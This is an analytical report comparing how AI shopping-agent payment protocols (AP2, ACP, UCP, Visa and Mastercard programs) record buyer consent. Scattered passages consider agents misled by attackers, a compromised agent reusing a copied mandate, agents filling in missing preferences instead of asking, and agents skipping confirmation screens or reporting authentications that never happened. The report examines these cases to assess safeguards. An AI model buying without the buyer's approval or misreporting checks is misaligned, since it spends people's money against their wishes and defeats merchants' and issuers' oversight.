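AP2's security guidance accepts that an attacker may mislead an agent into a poor purchase, and relies on the constraints to keep the worst-case "financial and logical impacts" strictly bounded. The constraints bound both kinds of impact in the gold shoe example, but only the financial kind in the household budget example. There, the agent can't spend more than $1,000, but it can spend all of it on things nobody in the house wants, and each purchase will pass every verifier's checks.

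### Recurring payments, one checkout

The buyer might try to narrow the household mandate by listing the goods. Version 0.2 makes this difficult, because its rules for repeated payments don't fit its rules for carts.

A simpler order would be one bag of coffee each month for a year. The Payment Mandate can express this schedule with a frequency of `MONTHLY` and a limit of 12. But AP2 requires every open Payment Mandate to refer to its open Checkout Mandate by hash, so all twelve payments depend on the same Checkout Mandate, and version 0.2 defines no recurrence constraint for Checkout Mandates. If the line items specify twelve bags, a cart with one bag fails because AP2's evaluation doesn't support splitting the list across several checkouts. If they specify one bag, each monthly cart passes the line-item check, but the agent may not present the mandate again after a successful purchase.

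Read literally, that ban also covers Payment Mandates, which would make the recurrence constraint pointless. Aviv and colleagues adopt a more workable reading, in which one open mandate may authorize several closed ones if its recurrence and budget constraints allow it. This solves the problem for the Payment Mandate. The merchant, however, checks only the linked Checkout Mandate and may never see the schedule, which weakens the argument that the Checkout Mandate should recur too.

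The practical workaround is to omit the line items and name only the shops. Any cart from those shops then passes the merchant's check. A buyer can therefore give an agent lasting permission to spend, but version 0.2 has no reliable way to attach a lasting description of the goods. The gap isn't simply an oversight, since the documentation leaves room for a future constraint that splits an order across checkouts and warns that whoever designs that constraint would have to prevent duplicate orders.

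### Two tickets close to the stage

Both the 2025 and 2026 texts use a harder example, a request for two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* describes a similar example from Google of buying in a person's absence, in which an agent secures limited-run event tickets the moment they become available.

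| The buyer's request | Constraint in version 0.2 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets | Line items, quantity 2 | Whether the seats are together |
| This concert, from this seller | Product IDs and allowed merchants | Little, if the IDs exist before the sale |
| As soon as they are available | None; the expiry and execution date set only outer limits | How fast the agent acts |
| Close to the main stage | None, unless the agent lists acceptable sections by ID | What counts as close, and which seats are best |
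| No more than $1,000 | Amount range, maximum 100,000 cents | How much of the money to spend |

The mandate preserves the price limit, and does so better than in 2025, when the limit was part of a sentence. It doesn't preserve the condition that the seats be close to the stage. An agent could turn "close" into a list of sections, such as A, B and C, but that list would be the agent's interpretation, and the buyer would have to notice if section C is behind a pillar. If the seller hasn't published its ticket IDs, the agent has nothing to list and would have to leave out the line items. The mandate would then cover anything the seller offers up to $1,000, not just tickets to this concert.

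Even a perfect list of constraints can't fully express the buyer's request for seats as close as possible, because constraints separate acceptable carts from unacceptable ones but don't rank the acceptable ones. Two seats at the back of section C for $400 and two in the front row of section A for $990 both pass. The better choice depends on how much more the buyer would pay for a nearer view, and no field records that amount.

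The specification also leaves unclear whether the friends may be seated in different sections. Suppose the list allows two tickets from section A or B, and the agent finds one in each. The flow method accepts this cart, since both tickets match and the total is two. But the field's description requires "one and only one" of the acceptable items, which would rule out the mixed pair, so one merchant could accept the order and another reject it.

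A developer could define a constraint for seats, such as a maximum row number and a requirement that they be adjacent. This would work well, but only at sellers that adopted it. Ticketing has few large sellers, and they might agree on a shared constraint. Shoes, sofas and birthday presents would each need their own constraints.

Aviv and colleagues require verifiers to enforce the constraints in an open mandate but don't assume that those constraints represent what the buyer wanted. They also note that an agent may fill in a missing constraint instead of asking, which can make the mandate too broad. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) sketches an alternative, a structured request that specifies what should happen when information is missing. In its example of rebooking a business trip, the agent must ask if it doesn't know when the meeting starts, and may act alone only if the trip is domestic,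 the cabin stays the same and the fare difference is no more than $200. For the concert, a similar rule could make the agent ask which sections count as close before anyone signs. The sketch is an illustration, not a working standard, and a person still has to anticipate which information might be missing.

### Calling the buyer back

In the 2025 text of AP2, the merchant judges whether an Intent Mandate is specific enough and brings the buyer back if it isn't. In the ticket example, the merchant finds three kinds of seats that fit the mandate and replies that it can't tell which one the buyer wants. The agent notifies the buyer, who picks one and signs a Cart Mandate. The merchant can also ask questions and have the buyer update the Intent Mandate with the answers.

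The same text also allows the merchant to sell the cheapest tickets that meet the criteria without asking. It predicts that merchants will weigh completed sales against returns and unhappy customers in deciding whether to ask. These interests only partly match the buyer's. A shoe shop that pays for return shipping has good reason to ask about the size, but a ticket seller with a no-refund policy and other agents waiting to buy has much less reason to ask about the view. Asking can also harm the buyer, because the good seats may sell out before they answer.

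Version 0.2 still lets the merchant force a confirmation, for instance when the request doesn't name a specific product. It also defines an error, `unresolved_constraint`, which a merchant or credential provider can return if it doesn't recognize a constraint or can't verify that the purchase meets it. The agent can then bring the buyer back to approve the finished cart, which turns the purchase into an ordinary "human present" one.

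For the tickets, this error helps only if the agent included "close to the stage" in the mandate. A seller that receives an unfamiliar seating constraint must refuse the automatic purchase, and the buyer may then get to choose. If the agent left the phrase out, the seller has no constraint to resolve, and the purchase goes through. To stop it, the seller would have to suspect a preference that the mandate doesn't mention, without the sentence that would have alerted a seller in 2025.

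A clear violation, such as tickets that cost $1,010, would presumably trigger the `invalid_mandate` error, which AP2 classes as terminal. The agent would then have to ask for a new approval, even if the buyer would happily have paid the extra $10. Independently of the constraints, any party to the payment can demand a step-up challenge, which, under the 2025 text, is also expected to bring an absent buyer back.

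In all these cases, someone other than the buyer decides when to interrupt. AP2's constraints have no setting for "ask me first", but *Mandato* (2026), a design for mandates on AI agents' actions in general, does. It puts each permission in one of three classes: the action runs automatically, waits for a person to confirm it, or is forbidden. The conditions are deliberately simple, such as exact values, lists and number ranges, so that software can explain each decision with one line per condition. With this scheme, the household buyer could let purchases under $50 go through automatically and confirm larger ones first. A number range still couldn't express "close to the stage", but the buyer could mark all ticket purchases for confirmation.

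### Expiry, notices and active mandates

An open mandate stays usable while the buyer is doing something else, possibly after they have forgotten it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task. That works well for the gold shoe, which has a one-hour limit, but less well for a price drop, because nobody knows how long the task will take. The shortest workable expiry is then as long as the buyer is willing to wait, and they may no longer want the shoes by the time the price drops.

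The agent should also give the buyer a way to manage active mandates and see the task each one serves. AP2 describes notifications as important even when the agent acts alone. A notification about a completed purchase comes too late to stop it, but if the agent has standing authority, a buyer who reads the notification may be able to stop the next one. After each successful purchase, the agent is supposed to narrow the remaining mandate, which often means not using it again.

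AP2 defines no procedure for canceling a mandate early and no error code for a canceled one. It permits additional fields from the underlying credential format, so a wallet and a credential provider could agree on a cancellation check, but AP2 doesn't require one. If a buyer deletes a mandate from the agent's list, an agent that works correctly will stop using it, but a compromised agent that kept a copy could continue to present it until it expired.

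The list may also be incomplete. When a separate wallet displays and signs the mandates, the documentation suggests that it could make sense to manage them there, but the specification does not cover this. A buyer who uses three agents with one wallet might therefore have to open three apps to see which agents are still allowed to spend their money.

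## Confirmation in chat assistant checkouts

Most of the chat checkouts that reached ordinary buyers in 2025 and 2026 ask the buyer to confirm before purchasing, whereas an open mandate would let an agent buy shoes overnight without asking. The best-documented example is ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which lasted about five months. It ran on OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), whose checkout has no mandates, so the merchant has to infer that a person agreed from the order and payment token ChatGPT sends.

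### Buying the shoes in ChatGPT

The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Architecture* divides a purchase among the buyer, the agent, the seller and a payment provider, which issues the token and processes the charge. A pair of running shoes at $92, with $6 shipping, goes through these steps:

1. The buyer asks for running shoes under $100. ChatGPT shows several pairs, and the buyer taps "Buy" on a grey one.
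2. ChatGPT opens a checkout session, which is a record of the order on the merchant's system. It sends the product's ID, the quantity and the delivery address.
3. The merchant returns the items, the tax, the shipping options and the total. The buyer picks standard shipping, and the merchant recalculates the total as $98.
4. The buyer confirms the order, the shipping and the payment details.
5. ChatGPT obtains a delegated payment token, a scoped token for this one checkout, from the payment provider.
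6. ChatGPT sends the merchant a request to complete the session, with the token attached.
7. The merchant accepts or declines the order, charges the token and returns the finished order.

OpenAI let ChatGPT subscribers pay with the card already on file, so those who accepted the default shipping may have needed only two taps, "Buy" and the confirmation.

The merchant's acceptance in step 7 is a business decision about stock, fraud and payment. ACP also protects against accidental duplicate orders. If a connection fails and ChatGPT resends the same request with the same key, the merchant returns the first result instead of shipping a second pair. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* requires merchants to demonstrate this before they go live.

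### What the token limits

Stripe calls its version of the delegated token a Shared Payment Token. A part of the token request called the allowance sets the limits. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* requires all six allowance fields, and Adyen, another payment processor, documents the same six.

| Field | Value for the shoes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `reason` | `one_time` | The token works for a single purchase |
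| `max_amount` | 9800 | The charge can't exceed $98 |
| `currency` | `usd` | The limit is in US dollars |
| `merchant_id` | The shoe shop | No other merchant can use the token |
| `checkout_session_id` | This order's session | The token belongs to this session |
| `expires_at` | For example, noon tomorrow | The token stops working after that time |

ACP supports only `one_time` as a `reason`, so these tokens can't give an agent standing authority. A buyer who wants coffee every month needs a new token for each purchase.

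The agent's company fills in the allowance, and the buyer doesn't have to see it. Stripe ties its token to the cart total, but ACP's own field only sets a maximum, and the documentation doesn't require that maximum to equal the cart total. If ChatGPT rounded the limit for a $98 order up to $100, the payment provider would let the shop charge $100.

A bigger gap is that the token identifies the session but not the items in it. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout* lets an agent replace the whole list of items while the session keeps its ID. Suppose the buyer confirms the grey shoes, ChatGPT obtains the token, and a software error then swaps in a blue pair at the same price. The purchase still meets the token's limits on merchant, amount, session and expiry time. Under AP2, the hash in the buyer's mandate would no longer match the cart. An ACP merchant could refuse changes made after the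 buyer confirms, but it doesn't know when that happens.

A few other fields in the token request might look like proof of the buyer's approval:

- Each request must include a fraud signal, and one possible value is `authorized`. It means that fraud screening recommends letting the request through. The only signal type so far concerns card testing, in which thieves try out stolen card numbers.
- The card details can include a result from 3-D Secure, the card industry's usual step-up challenge for online payments. That result concerns the cardholder's identity.
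- An optional signature lets the recipient verify the request itself. It isn't the buyer's signature.
- A free-form `metadata` field could hold a note such as "buyer confirmed at 14:05", but the agent's company would be the one writing it.

The token is therefore good evidence of a spending limit. It contains no proof that the buyer saw the cart.

### Confirmation as a product rule

OpenAI promised at the launch that users "explicitly confirm each step" before ChatGPT takes any action. That promise was about ChatGPT's own screens. ACP's architecture page also says the buyer reviews the checkout and authorizes payment in the agent's interface, but the request that completes a purchase requires only the session ID and payment data.

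The protocol wouldn't stop another company's agent with a customer's saved card from opening a session, obtaining a token and completing the purchase without showing anyone a screen. The merchant would receive the same kinds of requests as it does from ChatGPT. Contracts with merchants and payment providers may well forbid such purchases, and a company that made them would soon face angry customers.

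OpenAI's launch tests for merchants follow the same division of labor, covering addresses, shipping options, tokens, completed orders, errors and duplicate requests, but not the buyer's confirmation. This is reasonable, because a merchant can't test a screen that OpenAI displays. But the arrangement leaves the merchant, which handles refunds and chargebacks, without a signed acceptance in its own files. If a buyer later denies wanting the purchase, the merchant would need OpenAI's records.

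Adding a `buyer_confirmed` field to ACP would help only a little, since the agent's provider could set it to true even if the buyer hadn't confirmed. AP2 has a similar weakness when the provider signs on the buyer's behalf. But AP2 makes the provider sign a statement about a particular cart, which an investigator could later use as evidence against the provider, whereas ACP requires no one to make such a statement.

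A merchant that wants more assurance can require what ACP calls an intervention, such as a 3-D Secure check, either for every order or only under certain conditions. A person then has to respond before the payment goes through. The challenge screen typically shows the merchant and the amount, so the buyer could notice a $980 charge for $98 shoes, but not that the order is for a blue pair instead of a grey one.

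### The end of Instant Checkout

OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that The Information, a technology news site, broke the story and that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed it. Later that month, OpenAI said it had removed the feature because the first version lacked flexibility.

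The launch announcement promised more than a million Shopify merchants "soon", but The Keyword reports that only about 12 ever went live. According to Retail Systems, Shopify's president told an investor conference on 3 March that around a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools, including Google's as well as ChatGPT, so the number on ChatGPT alone may be lower.

Sales were weak too. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) puts the buy button's conversion rate (the share of shoppers who go on to purchase) below 1%, compared with an industry average of 3–4%. Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout since November 2025. Albu's *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (2026) reports that Walmart's conversion rate in the chat was about a third of the rate among people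 who clicked through to its website.

These figures don't justify blaming the confirmation step, because people who click through to a shop may already be closer to buying. Instant Checkout also started with single-item orders, which suit a ceramics seller on Etsy much better than Walmart, where shoppers often want several things at once.

The replacement moved the confirmation screen from ChatGPT to the merchant. Shopify merchants' customers went back to paying in the merchants' own stores, although Shopify had told merchants in September 2025 to expect "no links or redirects, just seamless commerce" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Walmart put its shopping assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT. Buyers log in to their Walmart account there, their carts synchronize, and they pay in Walmart's system. In March, Instacart was the only company with a direct checkout inside its own ChatGPT app,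 according to Shopifreaks.

On a merchant's page, the buyer may still approve choices that software has filled in. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and MoonPay Let ChatGPT Users Buy Crypto Without Leaving Chats* describes an app from the payment company MoonPay, in which a user can ask for $100 of Bitcoin. The app fills in the currency, the amount and the blockchain for the transfer, and the user confirms the rest on MoonPay's website. MoonPay then has a record of the customer's visit and click, evidence that OpenAI held under Instant Checkout. But a user who doesn't understand the differences between blockchains will probably accept the one the app chose.

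Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists Meta as a co-creator and dates the latest version to 17 April 2026, six weeks after Instant Checkout disappeared. The request formats described above are from the 30 January 2026 version. Other companies can therefore build checkouts on ACP without using ChatGPT's confirmation screen.

### Face ID before the card number

ChatGPT Wallet moved the confirmation back to OpenAI in November 2026. It serves OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that carry out tasks for users. The buyer adds a card once. Before each purchase, the buyer reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). If a saved card is already selected, approval may take little more than a glance at the phone.

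According to Constantin, the card network issues the payment token only after this approval. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date. OpenAI says businesses can accept it with their existing systems, so a shoe shop doesn't need to support ACP.

The order of these steps makes the confirmation harder to skip, because an agent that bypassed the approval screen would have no card number to enter at checkout. This works only if the agent can't trigger the token request itself, so OpenAI has to keep the approval software separate from the language model.

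Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. This record is closer to a closed mandate than anything in ACP's token. How much it helps a merchant in a dispute will depend on whether the merchant or the card issuer can obtain it and how precisely it describes the goods.

OpenAI expects users eventually to stop confirming each purchase and "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", within limits on spending, purchase categories or time periods that they approve in advance. Category limits would go beyond AP2's constraints. A buyer could permit groceries and exclude electronics, but someone would still have to decide how to classify items such as a $300 coffee machine.

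### Buying through Google

The *Checkout Capability* of Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) requires the user to finalize the checkout manually on a trusted screen unless the parties support AP2 mandates. The agent may fill the cart and choose the delivery address, but it must then pass the session to that screen, where the user reviews the details and places the order.

Google announced UCP as the basis for buying from product listings in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, and in its Gemini assistant. In the design it described in January 2026, the buyer pays through Google Pay with card and shipping details saved in Google Wallet. The buyer therefore mostly checks the details Google has filled in, then places the order.

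UCP has a rule on confirmation and ACP doesn't, but a merchant can't tell from an ordinary order whether the company running the agent followed it. Once a session has all the necessary information, its status becomes `ready_for_complete`, and the company can place the order with a software request. Shopify, for instance, gives agents a tool called `complete_checkout` that submits the payment and places the order. If the company sent that request without showing the buyer anything, it would break the rule, but the order could still go through. The mandates extension addresses this by giving the merchant a signature to check.

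The merchant can also require a review. UCP lets it return a finished checkout with the message `requires_buyer_review`, for example because the order exceeds $500 or is the customer's first. The agent must then send the buyer to the merchant's page. Another message, `requires_buyer_input`, covers missing details that the merchant can't collect through software, such as a delivery window. The agent is supposed to fix simpler problems, such as a badly formatted phone number, itself first, so the buyer may never learn of the change.

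UCP lets a merchant mark an allergen notice or safety warning as a "disclosure", which the company running the checkout must show next to the product it concerns. The company may not hide or collapse the disclosure, or let the buyer dismiss it. If its screen can't meet these requirements, the company must send the buyer to the merchant's page.

Google's other shopping feature doesn't depend on UCP. In the version it introduced in the United States in November 2025, the buyer tracks a product and sets a size, a color and a target price. When the price drops far enough, Google sends a notification. After the buyer checks the price and shipping details and tells Google to buy, Google's software completes the order on the shop's website with Google Pay.

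A buyer who wants shoes once they fall below $100 can use this approach without an open mandate. The assistant notifies the buyer when the conditions are met, and the buyer approves the actual price. However, a buyer who sees the notification the next morning may find the shoes gone or the price back at $120.

### Perplexity and Amazon

PayPal offers a checkout inside AI chats such as Perplexity, an AI search service. The checkout connects the buyer's PayPal wallet to the conversation, so the buyer doesn't have to enter card details at each shop.

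In April 2025, Amazon began testing "Buy for Me" for products it doesn't sell itself. The buyer taps a "Buy for Me" button in Amazon's app and reaches an Amazon checkout page showing the delivery address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method. After the buyer confirms, Amazon's software places the order on the brand's website. Approval looks familiar and takes about as many taps as an ordinary Amazon order. But the buyer never sees the brand's checkout, where the purchase happens, so Amazon's software has to catch any difference between the brand's price or return terms and those on Amazon's page.

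In November 2025, Amazon also added an option to Rufus, its shopping assistant, that buys a product automatically, without asking the buyer to confirm the order. The buyer sets a target price for a product in Amazon's store, and when the price reaches it, Amazon places the order with the buyer's default card and address. Amazon then notifies the buyer, who has a limited time to cancel. This is in effect an open mandate for one product at one maximum price, without the cryptography. Amazon doesn't need signed proof because it runs the agent, the store and the checkout, so no outside merchant has to verify the order.

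## Consent in Visa and Mastercard agent programs

Unlike Amazon, Visa and Mastercard run neither the agent nor the shop, and they normally learn of a purchase when the charge reaches them. Their agent programs, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, require an agent to register with the network and pay with a scoped token that no other agent can use. The network also receives a record of what the buyer asked for, which it can compare with the charge and, in principle, share with the card issuer.

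### Three moments of consent

A buyer can agree to a purchase by an agent at three different moments:

- At enrollment, the buyer agrees that this agent may use this card.
- With an instruction, the buyer agrees that the agent may look for running shoes this week and spend up to $150.
- With a final cart, the buyer agrees to one black pair in size 10.5, from one shop, for $138 including shipping.

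A user can confirm with a fingerprint or passkey when enrolling a card, when instructing the agent, or when approving the final cart. The log entry looks much the same in each case, showing that the right person used the right device at a given time, so it is of little use in a dispute until someone establishes which step it records. Consent at enrollment alone would amount to standing authority over the card. Consent to an instruction resembles an open mandate in AP2, and consent to a final cart resembles a closed one.

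### Enrolling a card with Visa

Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), which describes a pilot, covers the purchase from enrollment to receipt. Enrollment works roughly like this:

1. The buyer enters a card in the agent's app. The agent sends Visa an enrollment request with the buyer's phone number, an identifier such as an email address, and details of the device.
2. Visa turns the card into a token and returns the status `PENDING`.
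3. The issuer either accepts the buyer's device or challenges it.
4. If the issuer challenges it, the buyer proves their identity, for example with a one-time code from a text message or through the banking app.
5. The buyer creates a passkey in a small window that Visa's service displays inside the agent's page.
6. The token's status changes to `ACTIVE`.

The passkey works for one card on one device. Visa presents it as a way to avoid repeated calls to the issuer, so the issuer does most of its identity checking at enrollment. After that, the issuer still approves or declines each charge, but it doesn't need to take part when the buyer approves a purchase.

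The enrollment request also has an optional consent field. In Visa's example, it records the buyer's consent to personalization for one year, which means Visa can give the agent insights from the buyer's past purchases. This consent covers the use of data and does not authorize the agent to buy anything.

### An instruction for black running shoes

One of the guide's sample requests is for men's black running shoes in size 10.5, with positive ratings, for no more than $150. The agent converts the request into an instruction, which must include an ID, an expiry time, a description and a `declineThreshold`, evidently the amount above which Visa should refuse the payment. A preferred merchant, a quantity, a repeat interval and the buyer's original wording are optional.

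The $150 limit therefore goes into a field that software can compare with a charge. The instruction has no fields for the color, size or ratings, so the agent has to put them in the free-text description. AP2's line-item constraint can at least tie an approval to a product ID.

Visa requires evidence of authentication with every new instruction, and again when the agent changes or cancels one. An agent therefore isn't supposed to raise the limit from $150 to $300 without the buyer. But the mandatory evidence consists of the method, result and time of the check, all of which the agent's side fills in. The data from the passkey itself is optional when the agent creates an instruction. (Oddly, canceling one does require a passkey identifier.)

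Visa may enforce more than these fields suggest. Its current documentation requires agent providers to set up passkeys tied to the buyer's device and to pass certification before they handle live payments. The fields alone can't stop an agent from reporting checks that never happened, but a reviewer could reject a product that allows it.

### Before or after choosing the shoes

In the guide's sequence, the buyer authenticates the instruction before seeing any products. The agent then shows a list of shoes, the buyer picks a pair and a card, and the agent requests the payment credential from Visa.

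Another Visa page reverses the first steps. A cardholder named Julie picks the shoes she wants, then uses her passkey, and the agent completes the purchase. The payment company Juspay describes a similar order for its connection to Visa. The buyer selects a product and a card and authenticates on a Visa page, and the instruction is then set up from the result.

This difference affects what the passkey shows the buyer approved. Julie knows which shoes she is about to buy, so her approval comes close to consent to a final cart, provided the passkey screen identifies the shoes. A buyer who follows the guide's sequence uses the passkey to approve a limit and a description, then chooses a pair with an ordinary tap in the agent's app. Visa's guide requires that choice before the agent can get the credential, but the credential request has no field for proving that the buyer made it, so an agent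 that skipped the product list and picked the shoes itself could send an identical request.

### A trip to Europe and two widgets

The wording of the passkey screen matters in either order, and the screen may contain little detail. In *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a developer guide from Basis Theory, which stores card data for other businesses, the prompt displays either the merchant's name or a description of the instruction written by the developer. The guide's sample description is "plan and book a trip to Europe", for an instruction that has a $500 limit and expires in about five weeks.

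The same sample then requests a card number for that instruction. The order is for two items called "Widget" from Amazon, at $99.99 each, with delivery to San Francisco. These are surely placeholder values, but they illustrate the sequence well. The buyer approves a trip, the agent supplies the cart afterward, and the total of $199.98 is within the approved amount and period. The documented steps don't include a check that the items in the cart relate to the trip.

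A developer could avoid this by waiting until the cart is ready and writing "buy black running shoes, size 10.5, $138 with shipping" as the description. Approving the instruction would then be much like approving a finished cart. Basis Theory doesn't require this, but it does require the buyer to approve every instruction with a passkey, so a buyer who enrolled a card in January still has to respond before the agent can use it in March.

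The developer's app also has to tell the buyer that an approval is waiting, typically through a link in a chat, text message or email. Buyers used to approving payments this way may be easier to defraud with a similar link, although a passkey tied to the genuine website offers some protection.

### Releasing the card number

To get a payment credential, the agent sends Visa the instruction's ID, the merchant's name, country and web address, and the total. Visa's guide lists the products, quantities, delivery address and refund policy as optional. Basis Theory describes the credential it returns as a one-time card number with an expiry date and security code, which the agent can enter in an ordinary checkout form.

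Visa describes two checks meant to keep this number within the buyer's instruction. The first compares the agent's request for a credential with the authenticated instruction, and the second compares the merchant's charge with the agent's request. If the buyer allowed $150 and the agent requests $138 for one shop, the first check succeeds. If the shop then tries to charge $148, the second should catch it, even though the charge is within the buyer's limit.

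The second comparison is difficult in practice because the agent identifies the shop by its name and web address, while the charge arrives with an identifier from the shop's bank. A shop's trading name also often differs from the name on a card statement. Visa says a way of linking the two identifiers "must be available" for the system to work. Without it, Visa can compare the amounts but can't be sure that the money is going to the shop in the request.

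After the purchase, the agent reports the merchant, the amount and its own reference number to Visa, which answers with the status `COMPLETED` and a signed record. Visa calls these reports commerce signals and says they will simplify tracking and disputes. They can show that the agent reported a $138 purchase under a particular instruction. The required fields don't include the product, so if the shoes turn out to be blue, the signals may not show it.

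All of this is still a design. On the page about Julie, Visa describes the product as in development and the pictures as potential features, which may not be available everywhere. The statement that validation "ensures" a match with the buyer's instructions is likewise best read as a design goal. How much a match protects the buyer also depends on how specific the instructions are, since many different purchases would match "trip to Europe".

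### What the Trusted Agent Protocol shows a merchant

Many shops block automated visitors because the same kind of traffic can come from a shopping agent, a price scraper or a thief testing stolen cards. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop recognize agents that Visa has approved. An approved agent signs each request it sends to the shop's website. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key.

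A valid signature shows that the request came from that agent. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare worked with both card networks, and its *Securing agentic commerce* adds that the signatures include a timestamp and can't be replayed, so resending a copied request doesn't work. The merchant also learns whether the agent is there to browse or to pay.

None of this is evidence of what the buyer wants. VentureBeat reports that the agent can also send data about the buyer, such as whether they already have an account with the shop, and optional payment information. These parts have their own signatures, but according to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, a third-party description, the agent signs them with the same private key it uses for its requests. The shop therefore relies on the agent to identify the buyer correctly.

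Visa also uses the registration on its own side, checking the agent's signature when the agent requests a card number. A stolen instruction ID should therefore be useless without the agent's key. An agent can also connect through an intermediary, which Visa calls an Agent Enabler. The intermediary, rather than the agent, then holds the official identity for requesting tokens. Visa requires the intermediary to identify the relationship on every call but relies on it to keep its agents separate.

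### Agentic tokens at Mastercard

Mastercard Agent Pay has the same main parts. Mastercard allows only registered agents to make payments, and they pay with "agentic tokens" that Mastercard can trace to them. A token can carry limits on individual transactions, which would let Mastercard or the issuer refuse a charge that would have gone through with a stolen card number.

Mastercard's framework gives merchants more information about the buyer's consent than Visa's signature does. Mastercard says merchants receive "purchase intent data", which covers whether the buyer took part or the agent acted alone, the contents of the cart, the transaction limits, and when the permission is valid. A merchant that sees an autonomous order for $900 could hold it and ask the buyer to confirm. The data alone would not show whether the buyer had read the cart.

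Mastercard's main Agent Pay page gives little technical detail on consent. It mentions biometric authentication and describes "a future" in which intent is verified instead of assumed. In March 2026, Mastercard introduced the Verifiable Intent framework to explain technically how that would work.

### Signed by the buyer's device

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a version 0.1 draft, builds its proof in layers, each of which names the key that must sign the next one. Suppose a buyer asks an agent for a tennis racket and some balls, for under $300, from Tennis Warehouse:

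1. A credential provider, such as the buyer's bank, signs a credential that contains the buyer's email address, the last four digits of the card and the public key of the buyer's device. It lasts about a year.
2. The buyer's device signs the conditions: under $300, Tennis Warehouse only, and the public key of the agent that may act on them. This layer lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent picks a racket and balls, and signs two short-lived records. One gives the payment details to the card network, and the other gives the finished checkout to the merchant. Both contain the same hash, as in AP2, and they last about five minutes.

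Mastercard calls this the autonomous mode. In the immediate mode, the buyer is present, and the device signs the final cart and payment instead of conditions. This mode has no third layer because the agent has nothing left to decide and only forwards the approval. Mastercard's example is a purchase of three tennis balls for $5.99, and the approval lasts about 15 minutes.

As in AP2's user credential model, the buyer's device holds the signing key, so the agent's provider can't forge an approval on its own. But the draft doesn't specify how people get their keys or how companies protect them, so this safeguard depends on banks and wallet makers.

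Verifiable Intent also handles the red and blue shoes a little differently. The draft treats the amount, the payee and the merchant as conditions that software can enforce, and includes the product's name, brand, color and size for information. Software would not necessarily reject a blue pair because of its color, but the word "red" could remain in a record signed by the buyer's device, where an investigator could find it. Under AP2 version 0.2, the word might remain only in the chat history.

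Each party receives only the data it needs from that record, and the FIDO Alliance notes that no single participant sees all of it. This protects the buyer's privacy but limits what an issuer can check. An issuer that receives the payment details without the cart can confirm that $280 is less than $300, but can't tell whether the parcel contains a racket.

Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, introduced the framework in the post *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. Fourez expects merchants to use the record to decide whether an autonomous purchase needs another confirmation, and wrote that Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay "in the coming months". Agent Pay purchases made before that integration can't have had this proof, though Mastercard's general description of verified intent might suggest otherwise.

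### What the networks leave to others

Visa requires the cardholder to verify their identity at enrollment and asks for authentication with each instruction, but it does not require a separate authentication of the final cart. The agent's provider decides whether the buyer uses the passkey before or after a product is chosen, and either the provider or a company such as Basis Theory decides the wording of the approval. Before launch, Visa's lawyers ask Basis Theory's customers for two videos, one of a buyer adding a card and one of a buyer approving a payment. These videos give Visa some check on the approval screen, but they may not show how the product works in ordinary use.

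Verifiable Intent requires a signature on the final cart if the buyer is present, or on the purchase conditions if not. Mastercard's public description of Agent Pay covers both consent at enrollment and consent to an order, but doesn't specify which a given provider must collect for each purchase.

Issuers have limited influence over the content of an approval, even though their money is at risk. They decide how strictly to check a new device and whether to approve a charge, but they don't write the sentence beside the passkey button.

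### Live use in 2026

Mastercard opened Agent Pay first to Citi and U.S. Bank cardholders and planned to include all its US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season. Basis Theory confirms that Visa's program works with consumer cards from Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Capital One, and says it works with those from most other US banks too. JPMorgan Chase cards and business cards are exceptions. Some foreign cards can enroll but then fail at purchase, so enrollment doesn't yet mean the issuer will take part.

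In June 2026, Visa connected its network to ChatGPT. *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that this lets an agent buy from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa, whereas earlier attempts covered one retailer or a small group. A Visa executive gave the example of a customer who asks ChatGPT to find and buy wireless headphones for under $150. The example seems to involve no final confirmation, though Visa also promised spending limits, approved merchants and "required approval steps". It did not say which purchases would need approval. ChatGPT Wallet, which followed in November, initially required approval for every purchase.

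By late October, Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners and expected to double that number within months. In *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, Hobart-Williams (2026) quotes Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, as saying that agent transaction volume would remain "very small" relative to Visa's business for the next year. Visa expected automatic payment of business invoices, a very different task from choosing products for a shopper, to be among the first successes.

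According to research Mastercard cited in July, agents account for 0.4% of online purchases worldwide by number and 0.2% by value. If both estimates are right, the average purchase through an agent costs about half as much as the average online purchase, perhaps because people are trying agents on cheap things first.

Visa did not disclose how many of the 281 billion transactions it processed that year came from agents, or how many of those took place while the buyer was absent. Indirect evidence suggests that few took place in the buyer's absence. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reports McInerney's view that consumers use AI to shop but aren't yet handing control of payments to autonomous agents. In a Mastercard report, only one in ten people were willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. That is far below the 37% in PYMNTS's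 survey who would let an agent authorize payments, perhaps because "authorize" still allows the buyer to check the purchase before it is completed.

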